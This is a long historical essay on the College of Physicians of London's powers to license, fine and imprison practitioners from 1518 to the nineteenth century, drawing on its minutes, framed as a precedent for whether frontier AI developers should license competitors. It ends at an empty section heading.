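# The College of Physicians' Power to License, Fine and Imprison as a Precedent for Licensing Frontier AI Developers

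## The College, its legal powers and the question about AI

In 1518 Henry VIII founded the College of Physicians of London, a professional body now called the Royal College of Physicians. For most of the next two centuries it claimed the right to decide who could practise medicine in London and within seven miles of it. Its members examined newcomers, fined people who treated patients without their permission and sent some offenders to prison. Its history bears on whether the companies that train the most powerful AI models should issue the licences to do so, if the law required them.

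A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. Laws often define such models by the computing power used in training, the process by which a model learns from data. A frontier developer is a company or other body that trains frontier models. A training licence is the permission a developer must have before it begins training, which is separate from permission to release the finished model. A self-regulatory organisation writes and enforces binding rules for an industry and is run wholly or partly by that industry. It usually answers to a supervising agency, a government body that can approve, change or override its decisions. A persistent worry about such organisations is capture, in which a regulator comes to use its powers to serve those it regulates at the public's expense. Incumbents, the people or firms already established in a field, benefit when entry is restricted.

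Developers' one strong claim to the job of licensing is that they know more about frontier models than most governments do. They also have an obvious reason to refuse newcomers, who would compete with them. The College's physicians were in much the same position in Tudor London. Few outsiders could judge a physician's learning, and the practitioners the College turned away often competed with its members for patients.

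Writers on AI often draw comparisons with medicine, but mostly with its modern forms. Some use the government agencies that approve new drugs before sale as a model. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposes licensing AI engineers, using the licensing of doctors as her model. The College is rarely discussed, and no prominent proposal for frontier AI is based on its record. But it is a closer match than a drug regulator on the question of who should hold the power to license, because the people who granted and refused licenses were physicians themselves.

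### Medicine in London before the College

A Londoner who fell ill in the early sixteenth century might see a physician, a surgeon or an apothecary. Physicians had studied at a university, and they diagnosed and prescribed. Surgeons trained as apprentices and treated wounds, sores and teeth by hand; many were also barbers. Apothecaries also trained as apprentices, and they kept shops and made up the drugs. The Royal College of Physicians' *History* describes the three groups in roughly this way and adds that self-proclaimed physicians without adequate training were "undoubtedly doing more harm than good".

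In *The Personnel and Practice of Medicine in Tudor and Stuart England*, Roberts found that London had very few physicians outside great households, so in practice most people took their illnesses to barber-surgeons and apothecaries. By the late fifteenth century surgeons were combining medicine with surgery, making their own ointments and collecting medical manuscripts, some in English. In the 1520s London had about 60,000 people and no more than a dozen physicians, whose fees most people could not afford.

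London also had some rules. In 1300 the mayor ordered a surgeon to return a patient's fee and had the other London surgeons examine him and decide whether he could practise again. In 1423 the City let physicians and surgeons regulate medicine and surgery jointly, but the scheme broke down after the barbers persuaded the mayor that it did not cover their surgical work. By 1497 the barber-surgeons had appointed a doctor of medicine to instruct and examine people entering their craft. Roberts regards this as enlightened control that the reforms of Henry VIII's reign interrupted.

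Parliament stepped in with an Act of 1512. Goodall, a fellow of the College, printed the text in 1684 in *The Royal College of Physicians of London Founded and Established by Law*, a collection of the College's charters and statutes that he compiled to defend it against its critics. In the Act's preamble, Parliament complained that smiths, weavers and women were attempting difficult cures, partly by sorcery, and that this mostly harmed patients who "cannot discern the uncunning from the cunning". The main argument for licensing a profession is still that buyers who cannot judge quality need somebody to judge it for them.

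The Act gave the task to the Church. Nobody could practise as a physician or surgeon in London, or within seven miles of it, without the approval of the Bishop of London or the Dean of St Paul's. The bishop or dean had to call in four doctors of physic to help examine a physician, and other experts to help examine a surgeon. Elsewhere the bishop of each diocese did the same. Anyone who practised without approval forfeited £5 a month, half to the king and half to any member of the public who sued for it.

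Licensing by bishops worked badly in London. According to Roberts, no bishop ever granted a licence for medicine there, and only one of seven prosecutions for unlicensed medicine between April 1516 and June 1517 ended in a guilty verdict. Defendants argued that using a general knowledge of herbs was not practising medicine, or that a new disease such as syphilis needed treatments that were neither physic nor surgery.

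### The founders and the offices

On 23 September 1518, Henry granted the College's charter to his own physicians John Chambre, Thomas Linacre and Ferdinand de Victoria and to three other London physicians, Nicholas Halsewell, John Francis and Robert Yaxley. Cardinal Wolsey, the Lord Chancellor, supported their petition. The charter cited the example of well-governed cities in Italy. Its stated targets, in the Royal College of Physicians' published translation, *The Charter of Incorporation*, were men who professed medicine "more for the sake of their avarice" than from good conscience.

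Historians have doubted that the College's founders were free of avarice. Roberts thinks it "hardly deniable" that their motives were largely selfish, but grants that scholars like Linacre sincerely wanted to end magical and superstitious cures, and gives most weight to Wolsey. Plague had hardly left London since 1511, and an outbreak of sweating sickness in 1517 and 1518 kept the king away for long periods. An organised body of physicians could advise the government and serve in an emergency. Some readers may want to allow for Roberts's fellowship in a faculty of the Society of Apothecaries, the College's old rival. But the College's own charters also suggest self-interest. The 1518 charter appealed to the members' honour as well as to the public benefit, and the 1617 charter stated openly that getting rid of unskilled practitioners would bring the learned ones "more bountiful reward".

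The charter made the six men and "all men of the same faculty" in London a corporation that could own land, sue, and make rules for everyone practising medicine in the area. Each year the members chose a president and four officers to oversee the city's physicians. The four officers, who came to be called censors, examined applicants and tried and punished offenders.

The College's fellows were full members who could vote in its affairs. Its licentiates were physicians who were allowed to practise but had no vote. The text of 1518 contains no such second class; the College's own bye-laws kept licentiates out of its government. By the nineteenth century licentiates far outnumbered fellows. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the Earl of Durham told the House of Lords in 1834 that the College's list for 1832 contained 126 fellows and 272 licentiates. He was presenting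 a petition from 76 licentiates who wanted a share in running the College.

### The two penal clauses

The charter of 1518 contained two separate punishments, and much of the College's later legal trouble came from the relation between them.

One clause banned unlicensed practice, even by people who treated patients well. Nobody could practise medicine in London or within seven miles of it unless the president and College had admitted him by a letter under their common seal. The penalty was 100 shillings, or £5, for each month of unlicensed practice, with half going to the Crown and half to the College. The Act of 1512 had set the same sum but promised the private half to anyone who brought a case. Now the College both decided who could practise and collected money from those who practised without its admission.

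The other clause covered malpractice by physicians with or without a licence. It gave the four elected officers the "correction and government" of all physicians in the area, including outsiders. They could fine or imprison physicians, or punish them by other reasonable means, for "not well executing" their art. They could also inspect the medicines that physicians prescribed. The clause set no upper limit on fines or prison terms, and it gave no one a share of the fines.

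On a plain reading, anyone who practised without a licence owed a fixed sum for each month, while the College's officers could impose whatever fine or jail term they thought fit on those who practised badly. The charter did not say explicitly whether the College could also imprison someone who practised well but without a licence. The College acted as though it had this power, but in 1610 a majority of the Court of Common Pleas held that it did not.

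### What Parliament added

The king's charter had little effect until Parliament confirmed it in 1523. The Bishop of London held his licensing power under a statute, so only another statute could displace it, and the City authorities were unwilling to cooperate.

The 1523 Act ratified every article of the charter, including the penal clauses. It also had the six founders choose two more members to form a group of eight "elects", who would pick a president from among themselves each year. When an elect died, the survivors chose a successor, subject to approval by the College's examiners. The Act extended the College's reach beyond London. Nobody was to practise physic anywhere in England without being examined by the president and three elects, except graduates of Oxford or Cambridge who had completed the full course. The Act set no penalty for breaking this countrywide rule.

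In April 1524, Roberts reports, the College went outside the courts and persuaded the City to make apothecaries swear not to make up prescriptions for physicians outside the College. It seems to have been less sure of its new statute. The four known prosecutions of unlicensed practitioners between 1523 and 1540 were all brought under the old Act of 1512, and Roberts could not tell whether the College or private informers had started them. Only the prosecution of a tailor seems socially justified to Roberts. The other three defendants were surgeons or outside physicians in general practice.

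Two Acts of 1540 drew the boundaries between the trades more firmly. The first gave the College power over the apothecaries' goods. Each year it was to choose four physicians who, once sworn, could enter any apothecary's house in the City, inspect the drugs and, with the apothecaries' wardens, destroy whatever they judged defective. An apothecary who refused entry forfeited 100 shillings. The search was also a duty, at least on paper, since a chosen physician who wilfully failed to make it forfeited 40 shillings. The same Act excused the College's members from serving as constables or on the night watch, and allowed them to practise surgery on the ground that it was part of physic. The second Act merged the barbers and the surgeons into one company, which controlled surgery in London and for a mile around.

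Both bodies then prosecuted their competitors, and Parliament reacted. The College had a member of the barber-surgeons prosecute an apothecary and four men who combined surgery with medicine. The surgeons' company went further in 1542, when Thomas Gale, one of its leading members, brought cases against two women for treating sore breasts, a third for giving children a water for mouth sores, and a brewer named Margetson, who was in royal employment, for supplying an eyewash. The City protested, and the government introduced a bill.

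The preamble to the resulting Act of 1543 accused London's licensed surgeons of "minding only their own lucres" and of suing honest men and women who treated the poor out of charity. According to the preamble, most surgeons had little skill, charged great sums and often harmed their patients. The Act allowed any subject who knew about herbs, roots and waters to treat outward sores, wounds and swellings, and to give drinks for the stone, painful urination and agues (fevers), despite the 1512 Act or any other law.

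The Act's preamble praised people who took no payment, but its operative part did not make free treatment a condition of protection. Goodall nonetheless described the Act as a liberty for those who practised "without taking money or gain", and cited a judgment in support. If he was right, the Act protected charitable neighbours but left the College free to pursue anyone who earned a living from herbs. Roberts thinks the Act had the wider purpose of letting ordinary people have the simple treatments they could afford.

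In 1553, the first year of Mary I's reign, the College regained lost authority through an Act confirming that the 1523 Act was in full force despite any law to the contrary. Roberts treats this as repealing the herb-users' protection within London. But the 1553 Act does not name the 1543 Act, so the repeal depends on those general words, and the Act's meaning was disputed for decades.

The Act's main novelty concerned prisons. Every jailer in the area, except at the Tower of London, had to take in anyone committed by the president or by those the College authorised to punish offenders. The prisoner paid for his own confinement and was held without bail until the president and the College's authorised officers discharged him. A jailer who disobeyed forfeited double the prisoner's fine, and the Act capped any one fine at £20 for this purpose. The Crown and the College each received half of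 the forfeit. Mayors, sheriffs, constables and other officials had to help the College on request or stand in contempt of the queen.

The Act applied to offences or disobedience against "any Article or Clause" of the charter and the 1523 Act. This wording was the College's best argument that it could imprison people for unlicensed practice as well as malpractice, since the £5 rule was certainly one of the clauses.

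### The charter of 1617 and the failure after 1660

By Roberts's figures, London had about 300,000 people in the early seventeenth century and the College had some forty physicians. Surgeons and apothecaries were treating much of the population. The apothecaries belonged to the Grocers' Company, and some of them wanted to leave it, so the physicians offered to use their influence at court to get them their own company and a monopoly on selling medicines if they stopped making up drugs for the College's unlicensed rivals. Both sides got their grants in 1617.

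James I issued the College's new charter in October of that year, on the petition of its president, Henry Atkins, and other College doctors. It was the first royal grant that plainly allowed the censors to imprison people for unlicensed practice alone. Unlike the charter of 1518, it also limited the penalties. Any three of the four censors could impose a penalty.

| Offence under the 1617 charter | Highest fine | Imprisonment |
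|---|---|---|
| Practising without a licence | £3 | Up to 7 days, longer if the fine was unpaid |
| Giving harmful or unfit medicine | £10 | Up to 14 days, longer if the fine was unpaid |
| Physician ignoring a summons or refusing to answer | 40 shillings | Until payment, if the offender was present |
| Selling defective drugs, or departing from a prescription | £3 | Until payment |
| Witness failing to appear or refusing to testify | 20 shillings | None specified for the refusal itself |

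The old penalty of £5 a month remained alongside these. The College could sue for it in the royal courts, in the king's name or its own, and could now keep the Crown's half as well as its own. It could also keep all the fines the censors imposed. In return it owed the king a yearly rent, but it did not have to account to him for what it collected. According to the charter, the College was given this money to encourage it to sue.

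Under these texts, the same four censors could handle every stage of a practitioner's case. They examined him if he applied for a licence. If he practised without one, they could summon him, question him about his skill, call apothecaries and patients' servants to testify against him on oath, convict him, set the fine and send him to jail. The fellows who stood to gain his patients had chosen the censors, and the College kept the fines. The state supplied the jail and the jailer. Only the suit for £5 a month had to go before an ordinary court.

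The grant of 1617 was vulnerable because it came from the king alone, whereas the powers of 1523 and 1553 rested on Acts of Parliament. The civil war of the 1640s then removed much of the authority behind both the grant and the earlier powers, and London practitioners worked almost without restraint.

After the monarchy returned in 1660, the College tried to rebuild its position, and Charles II granted it another charter. *The College of Physicians in 1731* lists the members under that charter as a president, four censors, ten elects and twenty-six fellows. The College wanted Parliament to confirm the charter, as it had confirmed Henry VIII's. The apothecaries fought the bill, the surgeons opposed it less vigorously, and it did not pass.

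Opponents then argued that the 1523 Act had never become law. Of the thirty-six Acts on the parliamentary roll for that session, twenty-six carried the formula of royal assent, and the physicians' Act was among the ten that did not. Goodall replied over several pages that the Act appeared in every printed collection of statutes and that generations of judges had relied on it. Chief Justice Hale had also explained how a clerk might have left the formula off the transcript. The College won that point, but it was in no position to obtain wider powers when it still had to prove, in the 1680s, that its founding statute was law.

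### How the power to imprison ended

It is unclear when the College last sent anyone to prison, and no single law abolished the power. The censors jailed the Dutch physician Joannes Groenvelt for malpractice in the 1690s, decades after the outbreak of the civil war, which Roberts holds ended all hope of saving the College's monopoly and its "extra-judicial discipline". By 1834 the power seems to have fallen out of use. Durham complained to the Lords that the College could not protect the physicians it licensed, since its statutes "were not penal". He may have meant the bye-laws, but even so, the complaint would have been odd if the College had still been jailing its members' competitors.

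The UK Parliament's *Medical Act, 1858* might have led to the end of the College's power to imprison. Section 47 allowed the College to accept a new charter and a new name, the Royal College of Physicians of England. If it had accepted, it would have surrendered its later charters entirely, but it would have surrendered Henry VIII's charter and its rights under the 1523 Act only where they were inconsistent with the new charter. The power to imprison would therefore have ended only if it was inconsistent with the new charter. The Charity Commission's *Governing document The Royal College of Physicians of London* still lists Henry's charter of 1518, as amended in 1999, and the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP constitutional review* also names it among the instruments that govern the College.

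The UK Parliament dismantled the supporting statutes in stages. Section 5 of the *Medical Act, 1860* abolished the elects and passed their trusts to the censors, but left the penal clauses unchanged. The jailers' duty to receive the College's prisoners lasted almost ninety years longer, until the *Statute Law Revision Act, 1948* repealed the whole of the 1512 Act, what remained of the 1553 Act and one section of the 1523 Act. The 1948 Act was meant to remove spent or unnecessary enactments, and it expressly did not revive any punishment that was no longer in force. The year 1948 is therefore the firmest date for the end of the prison power's statutory backing, though the power had been out of use for much longer.

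## What the College's minutes show about prosecution and punishment

Most of what historians know about how the College used its powers comes from its own minutes, the Annals. They record the meetings of the Comitia, the College's governing assembly. They name hundreds of irregular practitioners, people the College pursued for practising medicine without its licence, whatever their training.

Two modern guides make the minutes easier to use. The Royal College of Physicians' *Annals index 1518-1608* lists everyone the College examined, licensed, elected or prosecuted in the first two volumes, with some entries continuing into the 1610s. Marcello Goncalves, one of the two archive volunteers who compiled it, notes that the minutes do not always explain the College's decisions. The second guide is a fuller database, and its *Introduction*, by the historians Margaret Pelling and Frances White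 (2004), describes 714 people whom the College tried to stop from practising between 1550 and 1640. They ranged from women with no formal education to men as well qualified as any member, and many were barber-surgeons or apothecaries who thought they had a right to give medicine. That is about eight new people a year, a small number for a city of London's size.

The College officers who wrote the minutes were also the prosecutors and judges. A defendant's words survive only in their summary, often with an insult added. *BUCK, Paul* (Pelling and White, 2004) records that in 1589 the censors asked a goldsmith named Paul Buck to define inflammation. He called it "a gradual increase of certain swellings and humours", and they judged him ignorant. A modern reader cannot tell from this one line how much worse his answer was than one a College fellow would have given.

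The officers also wrote up some entries well after the date at the top. British History Online's *BOMELIUS, Elisaeus &c* (2004), another page of the same database, includes a minute for 12 December 1569 that mentions that the physician Bomelius had hurried off to Moscow, even though the College did not release him from prison until June 1570. Some results are missing because the College kept them in a separate Book of Examinations, now lost. Goodall's history of the prosecutions is not an independent check, because the College's president and censors approved it for printing.

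The minutes also leave out most of London's patients. People cured by an irregular practitioner seldom had a reason to appear, and the index has few complaints about patients who died in the care of fellows. The minutes therefore cannot show whether irregular practitioners were more dangerous than the College's members. They are most believable where they embarrass the College, because nobody there had a motive to invent episodes such as a jailer letting its prisoner go or a nobleman's letter making it license someone it had called ignorant.

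### From complaint to release

A case usually began with a complaint from a patient, a widow, a rival practitioner or one of the College's own members. Some people attracted attention by advertising, as Hester Langham of Fenchurch Street did in 1606 with a notice on her door for a powder against chlorosis, or green sickness, an illness of young women. The College's beadle, its messenger, then summoned the accused before the censors.

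Accused people who failed to appear could be arrested. In June 1597 the College ordered John Carter and Edward Owen to prison for failing to answer a complaint. If the accuser failed to appear, the censors often postponed the case.

Many defendants confessed. The censors questioned others about medical theory, especially the work of Galen, the ancient Greek physician whose writings dominated university teaching. In 1596 a Mistress Woodhouse told them that pepper was cold, but Galen's followers classed it as hot. The question tested book learning, which few irregular practitioners had, and showed little about whether her patients recovered. She also claimed to cure bewitched people by sorcery, which gave the censors better reason for concern.

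If the censors found against a practitioner, they could simply forbid further practice. They could also impose a fine, commonly between 20 shillings (£1) and £20, or demand a bond. A bond was a written promise to pay a larger sum if the person practised again, and a husband or friend often stood as guarantor. Joan Thumwood, a barber-surgeon's wife, confessed in December 1581 to treating children. Her husband offered a bond of £20, then returned with members of the Barber-Surgeons' company and added another £10, and the College let her go unpunished.

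The censors used prison both to punish and to extract money or a bond. *BAXTER, Emma* (Pelling and White, 2004) gives one case in full. The College committed Emma Baxter, an "ignorant and bold woman", to prison on 7 February 1572 "because she practised medicine". On 11 February her husband William and a citizen named Nicholas Staples stood surety that she would not practise again, in London or elsewhere. The Comitia released her that day with an order to pay 3s. 4d. for her prison expenses. The minute mentions no patient, treatment or complaint.

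### How the cases ended

The index entries under A, B and C give a rough picture of the usual outcomes. They list 69 people accused of practising without permission or of malpractice, excluding fellows disciplined for other matters and people who appear only as candidates for admission. The table counts each person once, by the most serious outcome listed under their name, even if it came after 1608.

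| Gravest outcome in the index, letters A to C | People |
|---|---|
| Prison, arrest or an order for prison | 19 |
| Fine | 15 |
| Ban on practice | 8 |
| Reprimand or unspecified punishment | 7 |
| Repayment to a patient | 1 |
| Dismissal or settlement without penalty | 4 |
| None recorded | 15 |
| Total | 69 |

Just over a quarter of the accused faced prison, and about a fifth have no recorded outcome. The true share facing prison was probably higher, because the volunteers' index is incomplete. For example, it omits two of Francis Anthony's three prison terms and the fines and imprisonment that the censors imposed on Buck between 1596 and 1603.

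The censors' fines were small compared with the statutory £5 a month. Buck said in 1589 that he had practised in the City for six years, which would have come to £360 at that rate, but the censors fined him £10. They also bargained over fines. In 1603 they cancelled a surgeon's fine when they learned that he was a pauper, and in 1610 they let another surgeon, Peter Chamberlen, off half of a 40-shilling fine. Some later penalties were heavier. *Collectanea Medica*, a collection of medical anecdotes and extracts, reports that an apothecary named Buggs was fined £50 and sent to the Fleet prison in the reign of Charles I.

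Some payments look more like a charge for staying in business than a punishment. The College took money from Edward Owen for years without keeping him away from patients. In August 1597 it let him choose between paying £40 and giving up medicine, or paying 40 shillings and carrying on at his own risk. (The £40 may have been a bond.) In 1601 Owen confessed to taking money for treatments in which two patients had died. The College jailed him in 1602 and fined him £20 after an eight-year-old boy he had fumigated died. He paid another £10 on the spot in 1606. In 1608, according to the Royal College of Physicians' index, none of the fellows wanted to treat him harshly, and they agreed to overlook his past offences for £10 in two instalments.

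### Harm to patients and the missing licence

The index records a death or injury for only 11 of the 69 people counted. Seven more faced some other complaint about treatment, such as trickery, a failed cure or unspecified mistreatment. The index records no complaint of bad treatment for the remaining 51, about three-quarters of the total. The College acted against them because they lacked a licence or were in a dispute over its authority.

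An allegation of harm also made little difference to who faced prison. Three of the 11 people accused of causing death or injury did, compared with 16 of the other 58, or slightly more than a quarter of each group. These figures provide no evidence that the College reserved its harshest penalty for its most dangerous opponents, though the numbers are small and the index may omit some harm that the censors knew about.

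The College's answer to this was that a licensing law is meant to stop unqualified people before they hurt anyone, so a case can serve a purpose even if no patient was injured. The College jailed a silk weaver who did not know what was in his own potion and a tallow chandler who handed out purgatives, and both might reasonably have worried a regulator before anybody died.

The small penalties in cases where somebody had died are harder to explain. In July 1600 a Mrs Luke blamed Edward Bayley and William Besse for her husband's death. Three surgeons dissected the body and gave evidence against both men, which was a serious inquiry for the time. The College had fined one of the surgeons, Roger Jenkins, more than once for unlicensed practice. Bayley and Besse each paid 40 shillings, the same fine William Compton had received in 1589 for unlicensed practice with no harm mentioned.

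Goncalves finds William Forrester's record troubling and asks what it implies about how consistently the College decided cases. The College jailed Forrester in 1594 after patients complained that his treatments were useless. Between 1597 and 1607 people blamed him for the deaths of a pregnant woman, a man he had purged and a woman he had neglected, but no outcome is recorded for any of these accusations.

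Fellows could expect gentler treatment. In 1607 servants of the late Lord Chief Justice, Sir John Popham, accused Thomas Rawlins, by then a fellow, of giving their master too many medicines for a man of his age. The College asked why he had treated Popham without other fellows, and told him to show his recipes and charge a fairer price.

In other cases the College did useful work for patients. George Gascoyne complained in December 1569 that a pill from the shop of John Chandler, a grocer, had harmed his son. The president called in the heads of the Grocers' Company and asked the Queen to ban the pills, which she did the next day. The College also helped dissatisfied patients recover their money. In 1607 it ordered a man named Colson to return 21 shillings to Agnes Johnson, whom he had failed to cure. Elizabeth Googe presumably found the College useful, since she kept returning to it, complaining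 about at least four practitioners between 1607 and 1611. The College ordered two of them to repay her.

### Buck and Anthony

Paul Buck appeared repeatedly before the censors over almost thirty years. At his first hearing, on 6 June 1589, he admitted he was uneducated but said he could cure all diseases with purgatives and a correct diet. He had read Paracelsus, the Swiss physician who rejected much of Galen. The censors fined and jailed him, but he was out by 25 June, and the president had to ask the Lord Mayor why.

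On 2 July Buck refused to stop treating people or to give a bond. He said he would continue on his own authority and would always be ready to help anyone in need. The censors sent him back to the Wood Street Counter, a City jail, until he repented. In December a shoemaker complained that he had paid Buck for a cure and received no medicine.

Sir Francis Walsingham, the Queen's secretary, wrote on Buck's behalf in February 1590. The College persuaded him to leave the matter to it, but was ready to be merciful out of respect for him. Buck would not leave his cell to hear its terms. In May the warden released him without authority. The College decided to take the jail's keeper to court, but Pelling and White's entry gives no result.

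Buck confessed again in 1592. Charles Howard, the Lord High Admiral, wrote on his behalf in 1593, but the College refused him a licence the following year. It fined him in 1596 and 1600, and jailed him again in 1603. In August 1607 it charged him with treating a man who was rumoured to be dead and with using a mercury ointment, then fined him and jailed him until he paid. The index records a fine of £10 for that hearing and the database records £5, so single figures may be unreliable. Londoners were still complaining about him in 1617.

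Francis Anthony was a Cambridge graduate who sold medicines made from gold. The censors examined him in November 1600, found him inadequate in every branch of medicine and forbade him to practise. Pelling and White (2004), in *ANTHONY, Francis*, list three prison terms over the next fifteen months. The first began on 5 December 1600 and ended after about two weeks, when the Archbishop sent a letter. In May 1601 Anthony confessed to giving an epileptic the same pill he had given to a man who died within three days. He refused to pay a £5 fine, so the censors jailed him and raised the fine to £20. In February 1602 he admitted treating two more people, one of whom was now dead and the other dangerously ill. This time he stayed in prison until August, despite his wife's plea in June.

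The accusations then became more serious, but the punishments stopped. In 1604 members of the College said that Anthony had caused the death of a Captain Lee and made a woman's teeth fall out. In November 1606 another practitioner reported that a priest named Martin had died after violent vomiting and diarrhoea caused by one of Anthony's medicines. Anthony had apparently called the medicine a last attempt that would either kill or cure. Neither guide gives an outcome.

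Anthony was absent whenever the College heard these charges. In April 1609 he ignored another summons, and the officers noted that they had "waited an hour". They planned to indict him in 1612 and again in 1616. He had gone to prison earlier, when he attended the hearings and confessed, but no penalty is recorded after he stopped attending. The biographical article *Anthony, Dr. Francis* describes a large and profitable practice that let him live hospitably and give freely to the poor until he died in 1623.

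### Patrons

At least ten of the 69 people in the count had help from a courtier, a bishop, a City official or another prominent person. Seven of the ten were among the 19 who faced prison.

Elisaeus Bomelius, a Dutch-born physician and astrologer, was in prison for unlicensed practice by December 1569. His wife petitioned for his release with a letter from the Lord Treasurer, arguing that he had already given satisfaction to the Queen. The College wanted £20 for the offence, £15 for its costs and a promise never to practise again. It explained that the payment "would lessen his gains". In January William Cecil, then the Queen's secretary, also wrote about the case. The College's president and a colleague went to see Cecil, who, according to the minute, assured them that he too would like Bomelius out of the kingdom. In June the fellows agreed to release Bomelius on a bond of £100 against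 further practice anywhere in England. Goncalves writes that he escaped with an ambassador's help, but according to the minute quoted by British History Online, the College let him go. Bomelius went to Moscow and died in prison there in 1574.

John Banister, a well-known surgeon who had served at sea and held a licence from Oxford University to practise medicine, fared better. When the College summoned him in November 1587, he replied that the Queen had sent him to attend a lord. The Royal College of Physicians' *John Banister* prints the letter that Elizabeth I sent in July 1593. She wrote that she had heard no complaint against him and that the College was to let him practise medicine and surgery "without any yor interruption, molestation, or suite" unless it found just cause to object. In February 1594 the College licensed him, on condition that he call in a fellow for every serious and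 dangerous illness. This gave his sickest patients a second opinion and the fellows a share of his work.

Other letters helped people whom the College had called incompetent. In March 1586 it described Alice Leevers as "an unskilled woman, and a demented old wife". It then pardoned her and allowed her to practise, because Lord Hunsdon, the Lord Chamberlain, had written on her behalf.

Leonard Poe rose much further. In 1589 the College found him "completely unlearned and ignorant of medicine". The Earl of Essex repeatedly wrote on his behalf, and in 1596 the College let him treat a short list of diseases, including syphilis and gout. Between 1597 and 1601 accusers blamed him for the deaths of five patients. The College jailed him in 1598 until the Queen's councillors arranged a settlement, and fined him £15 for the last death. It gave him a full licence in 1606 at the Earl of Suffolk's request.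 In 1609 it made him a fellow, when he was the king's physician and four lords had proposed him.

The College did resist some patrons. Walsingham wrote on behalf of Buck and two other people in the index, Margaret Kennix and John Not, and the College defended its position each time. In 1595 it kept Thomasina Scarlet in prison despite a letter from several nobles.

The College could also rely on the judges, up to a point. In April 1602 Roger Jenkins and another surgeon, Simon Read, complained from prison to Lord Chief Justice Popham, who took the College's side. When Jenkins's friends offered security for him, Popham replied that he could not release him, since the law gave that privilege to the president and censors. The exchange comes from Goodall's account, which is reproduced in part by Linguistic DNA, a research project on early English texts. Both men returned to prison, but Read was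 free within a month because the Bishop of London had written to the College.

Many of the patrons who wrote these letters were also patients, so the letters should not all be read as corruption, although Poe's career supports that reading. The College had jailed the surgeon John Lumken on accusations that he had endangered one patient's sight and killed another. In July 1605 the Earl of Northumberland wanted him released so that Lumken could treat him and his brother, and Lumken was freed after eight days in prison. In 1615 the Archbishop of Canterbury wrote that a Mrs Paine, whom the College had fined and jailed seven years earlier over a patient's death, had treated one man better than any physician. The patrons' letters are the nearest thing in the minutes to testimony from satisfied patients, though only patients with rank could expect the College to listen.

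### What prison achieved

Prison seems to have worked on some people. The index lists no later charge against Emma Baxter. The apothecary William Hutton went to prison in April 1606 for ignoring a summons, and in May he promised to keep to an apothecary's work. The College ordered John Carter to prison in 1597, and two years later he offered to leave London for good if it did not punish him again.

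Others went straight back to practising medicine. Of the 19 people in the count who faced prison, five later faced a further charge before the censors. The index lists no later charge against the other 14, but some of them may have moved away, died or gone unnoticed. Six of the 19 escaped, hid from arrest or got out with an official's help. One, John Clark, took refuge in the Lord Chamberlain's house in 1603, and the College had to send two doctors to ask for his return.

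Thomasina Scarlet's case lasted twenty-two years. In 1588 she confessed to giving medicines or advice to about a hundred people, and she promised to stop. By 1595 she was in prison and refusing to promise this again, although she told the censors that she could not read and knew nothing of medical theory. In 1598 they fined her £10 and jailed her again. She had treated a man's ulcerated knee with mercury and given him antimony, and he was now paralysed. They jailed her once more in 1603. In 1610 they released her as an old woman, on another promise. If the accusations were true, London's patients needed protection from her, and three spells in prison had not provided it.

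The College had little control over people who made their living from medicine and had customers waiting. David Ward went to prison in 1586 and sued over it. In 1603 he told the censors that he had been practising in London for thirty-six years. John Not refused to stop even while he was in prison, and later fled abroad with his fines unpaid. George Baker, a surgeon in the Queen's service, refused to attend. According to Goncalves, he marvelled that the president should be "so saucy as to send for him". The index lists no penalty against him.

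The College could also boycott apothecaries. In the reign of Charles I, the president warned the fellows not to send prescriptions to six named apothecaries, according to another passage from Goodall in Linguistic DNA. A boycott required no jailers or lawsuits, but it worked only against people who needed the physicians' business.

In a later royal grant, extracted by Linguistic DNA, the king praised the College's "constant and indefatigable" efforts but said that the number of unskilled and unlicensed practitioners in London had "much increased" and was still growing daily. The College had good reason to encourage that view when it wanted wider powers, so the grant is poor evidence of how many such practitioners there were. But if its prosecutions had been working, the College probably would not have let the king say this.

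## How the College treated qualified outsiders

Qualified outsiders were practitioners whose training equaled a member's but whom the College refused, punished or kept from full membership. University doctors were harder to dismiss as ignorant than a goldsmith who could not define inflammation. Between the 1550s and the 1830s there were enough qualified outsiders to test whether the College really sorted people by competence.

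### The entry examination

In the 1680s an applicant faced three examinations in Latin before the president and censors and then had to call on every fellow, according to *The Statutes of the College of Physicians London*. A hostile editor published the statutes in 1693 with a complaint to Parliament. A century earlier, according to the College's minutes, the censors examined some people two or three times. A doctor who passed became either a licentiate or a candidate, the latter being a junior rank from which the College chose its fellows. He also had to pay the College. John Gifford, licensed in 1598, owed £4 that year and 40 shillings a year until he became a fellow.

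The censors' questions relied heavily on Galen. On 5 July 1608 they examined Robert Allot, a Cambridge doctor of medicine, decided that he had not read enough Galen and told him to read him more diligently. The Royal College of Physicians' index contains no complaint from any of Allot's patients. Edward Jordan, who had a degree from Padua, failed in July 1595, and the censors gave him until Christmas to read Galen's books. He returned in November much improved, and two years later he was a fellow. In 1593 James Mosanus Vesius brought letters confirming his doctorate from Cologne. The censors advised him to read Galen and practise in Germany for another four years.

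Thomas Hood, a Cambridge doctor, admitted in 1595 that he had not read Galen. The censors liked his modest manner and let him practise if he called in a fellow for serious cases. By February 1597 he still had not read Galen and said he had read more recent authors instead, so they banned him. In July they examined him again and made him a licentiate. He may have read Galen in those five months, but he is unlikely to have become a much safer doctor.

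*Good Advice and Little Medicine* (Cook 1994) helps explain why learning counted for so much. In the learned tradition, a physician advised his patient much as a lawyer advised a client, and good advice on how to live mattered more than strong medicine. On that view, a physician who lacked learning had little to offer. Cook notes that the College's seventeenth-century statutes had many long rules on how members should behave towards each other and outsiders, but no ethical rules.

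An examination on Galen tested Latin, years of study and the ability to reason within a theory that the fellows shared, and it could expose an impostor. But, like the question Mistress Woodhouse was asked about pepper, it showed little about how well a candidate's treatments worked, and it could count against a doctor who had learned something newer.

The College could also punish disagreement. In December 1559 it gave John Geynes a month to prepare his criticisms of Galen, and threatened him with jail when he failed to appear. He then brought the president twenty-two examples of Galen's mistakes. They argued for three days, until Geynes apologised because he could not fully prove his claims, and signed a statement admitting his errors. The College made him a fellow in November 1560. It had at least listened to his evidence, but he could not join while he still disagreed.

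Physicians who had passed the examination could later disagree with Galen and keep their standing in the College. William Harvey, another Padua graduate, passed the censors' examination in 1603 and became a fellow in 1607. He later showed that the blood circulates, which contradicted Galen, and he remained one of the College's most honoured members.

### Doctors whom the College prosecuted

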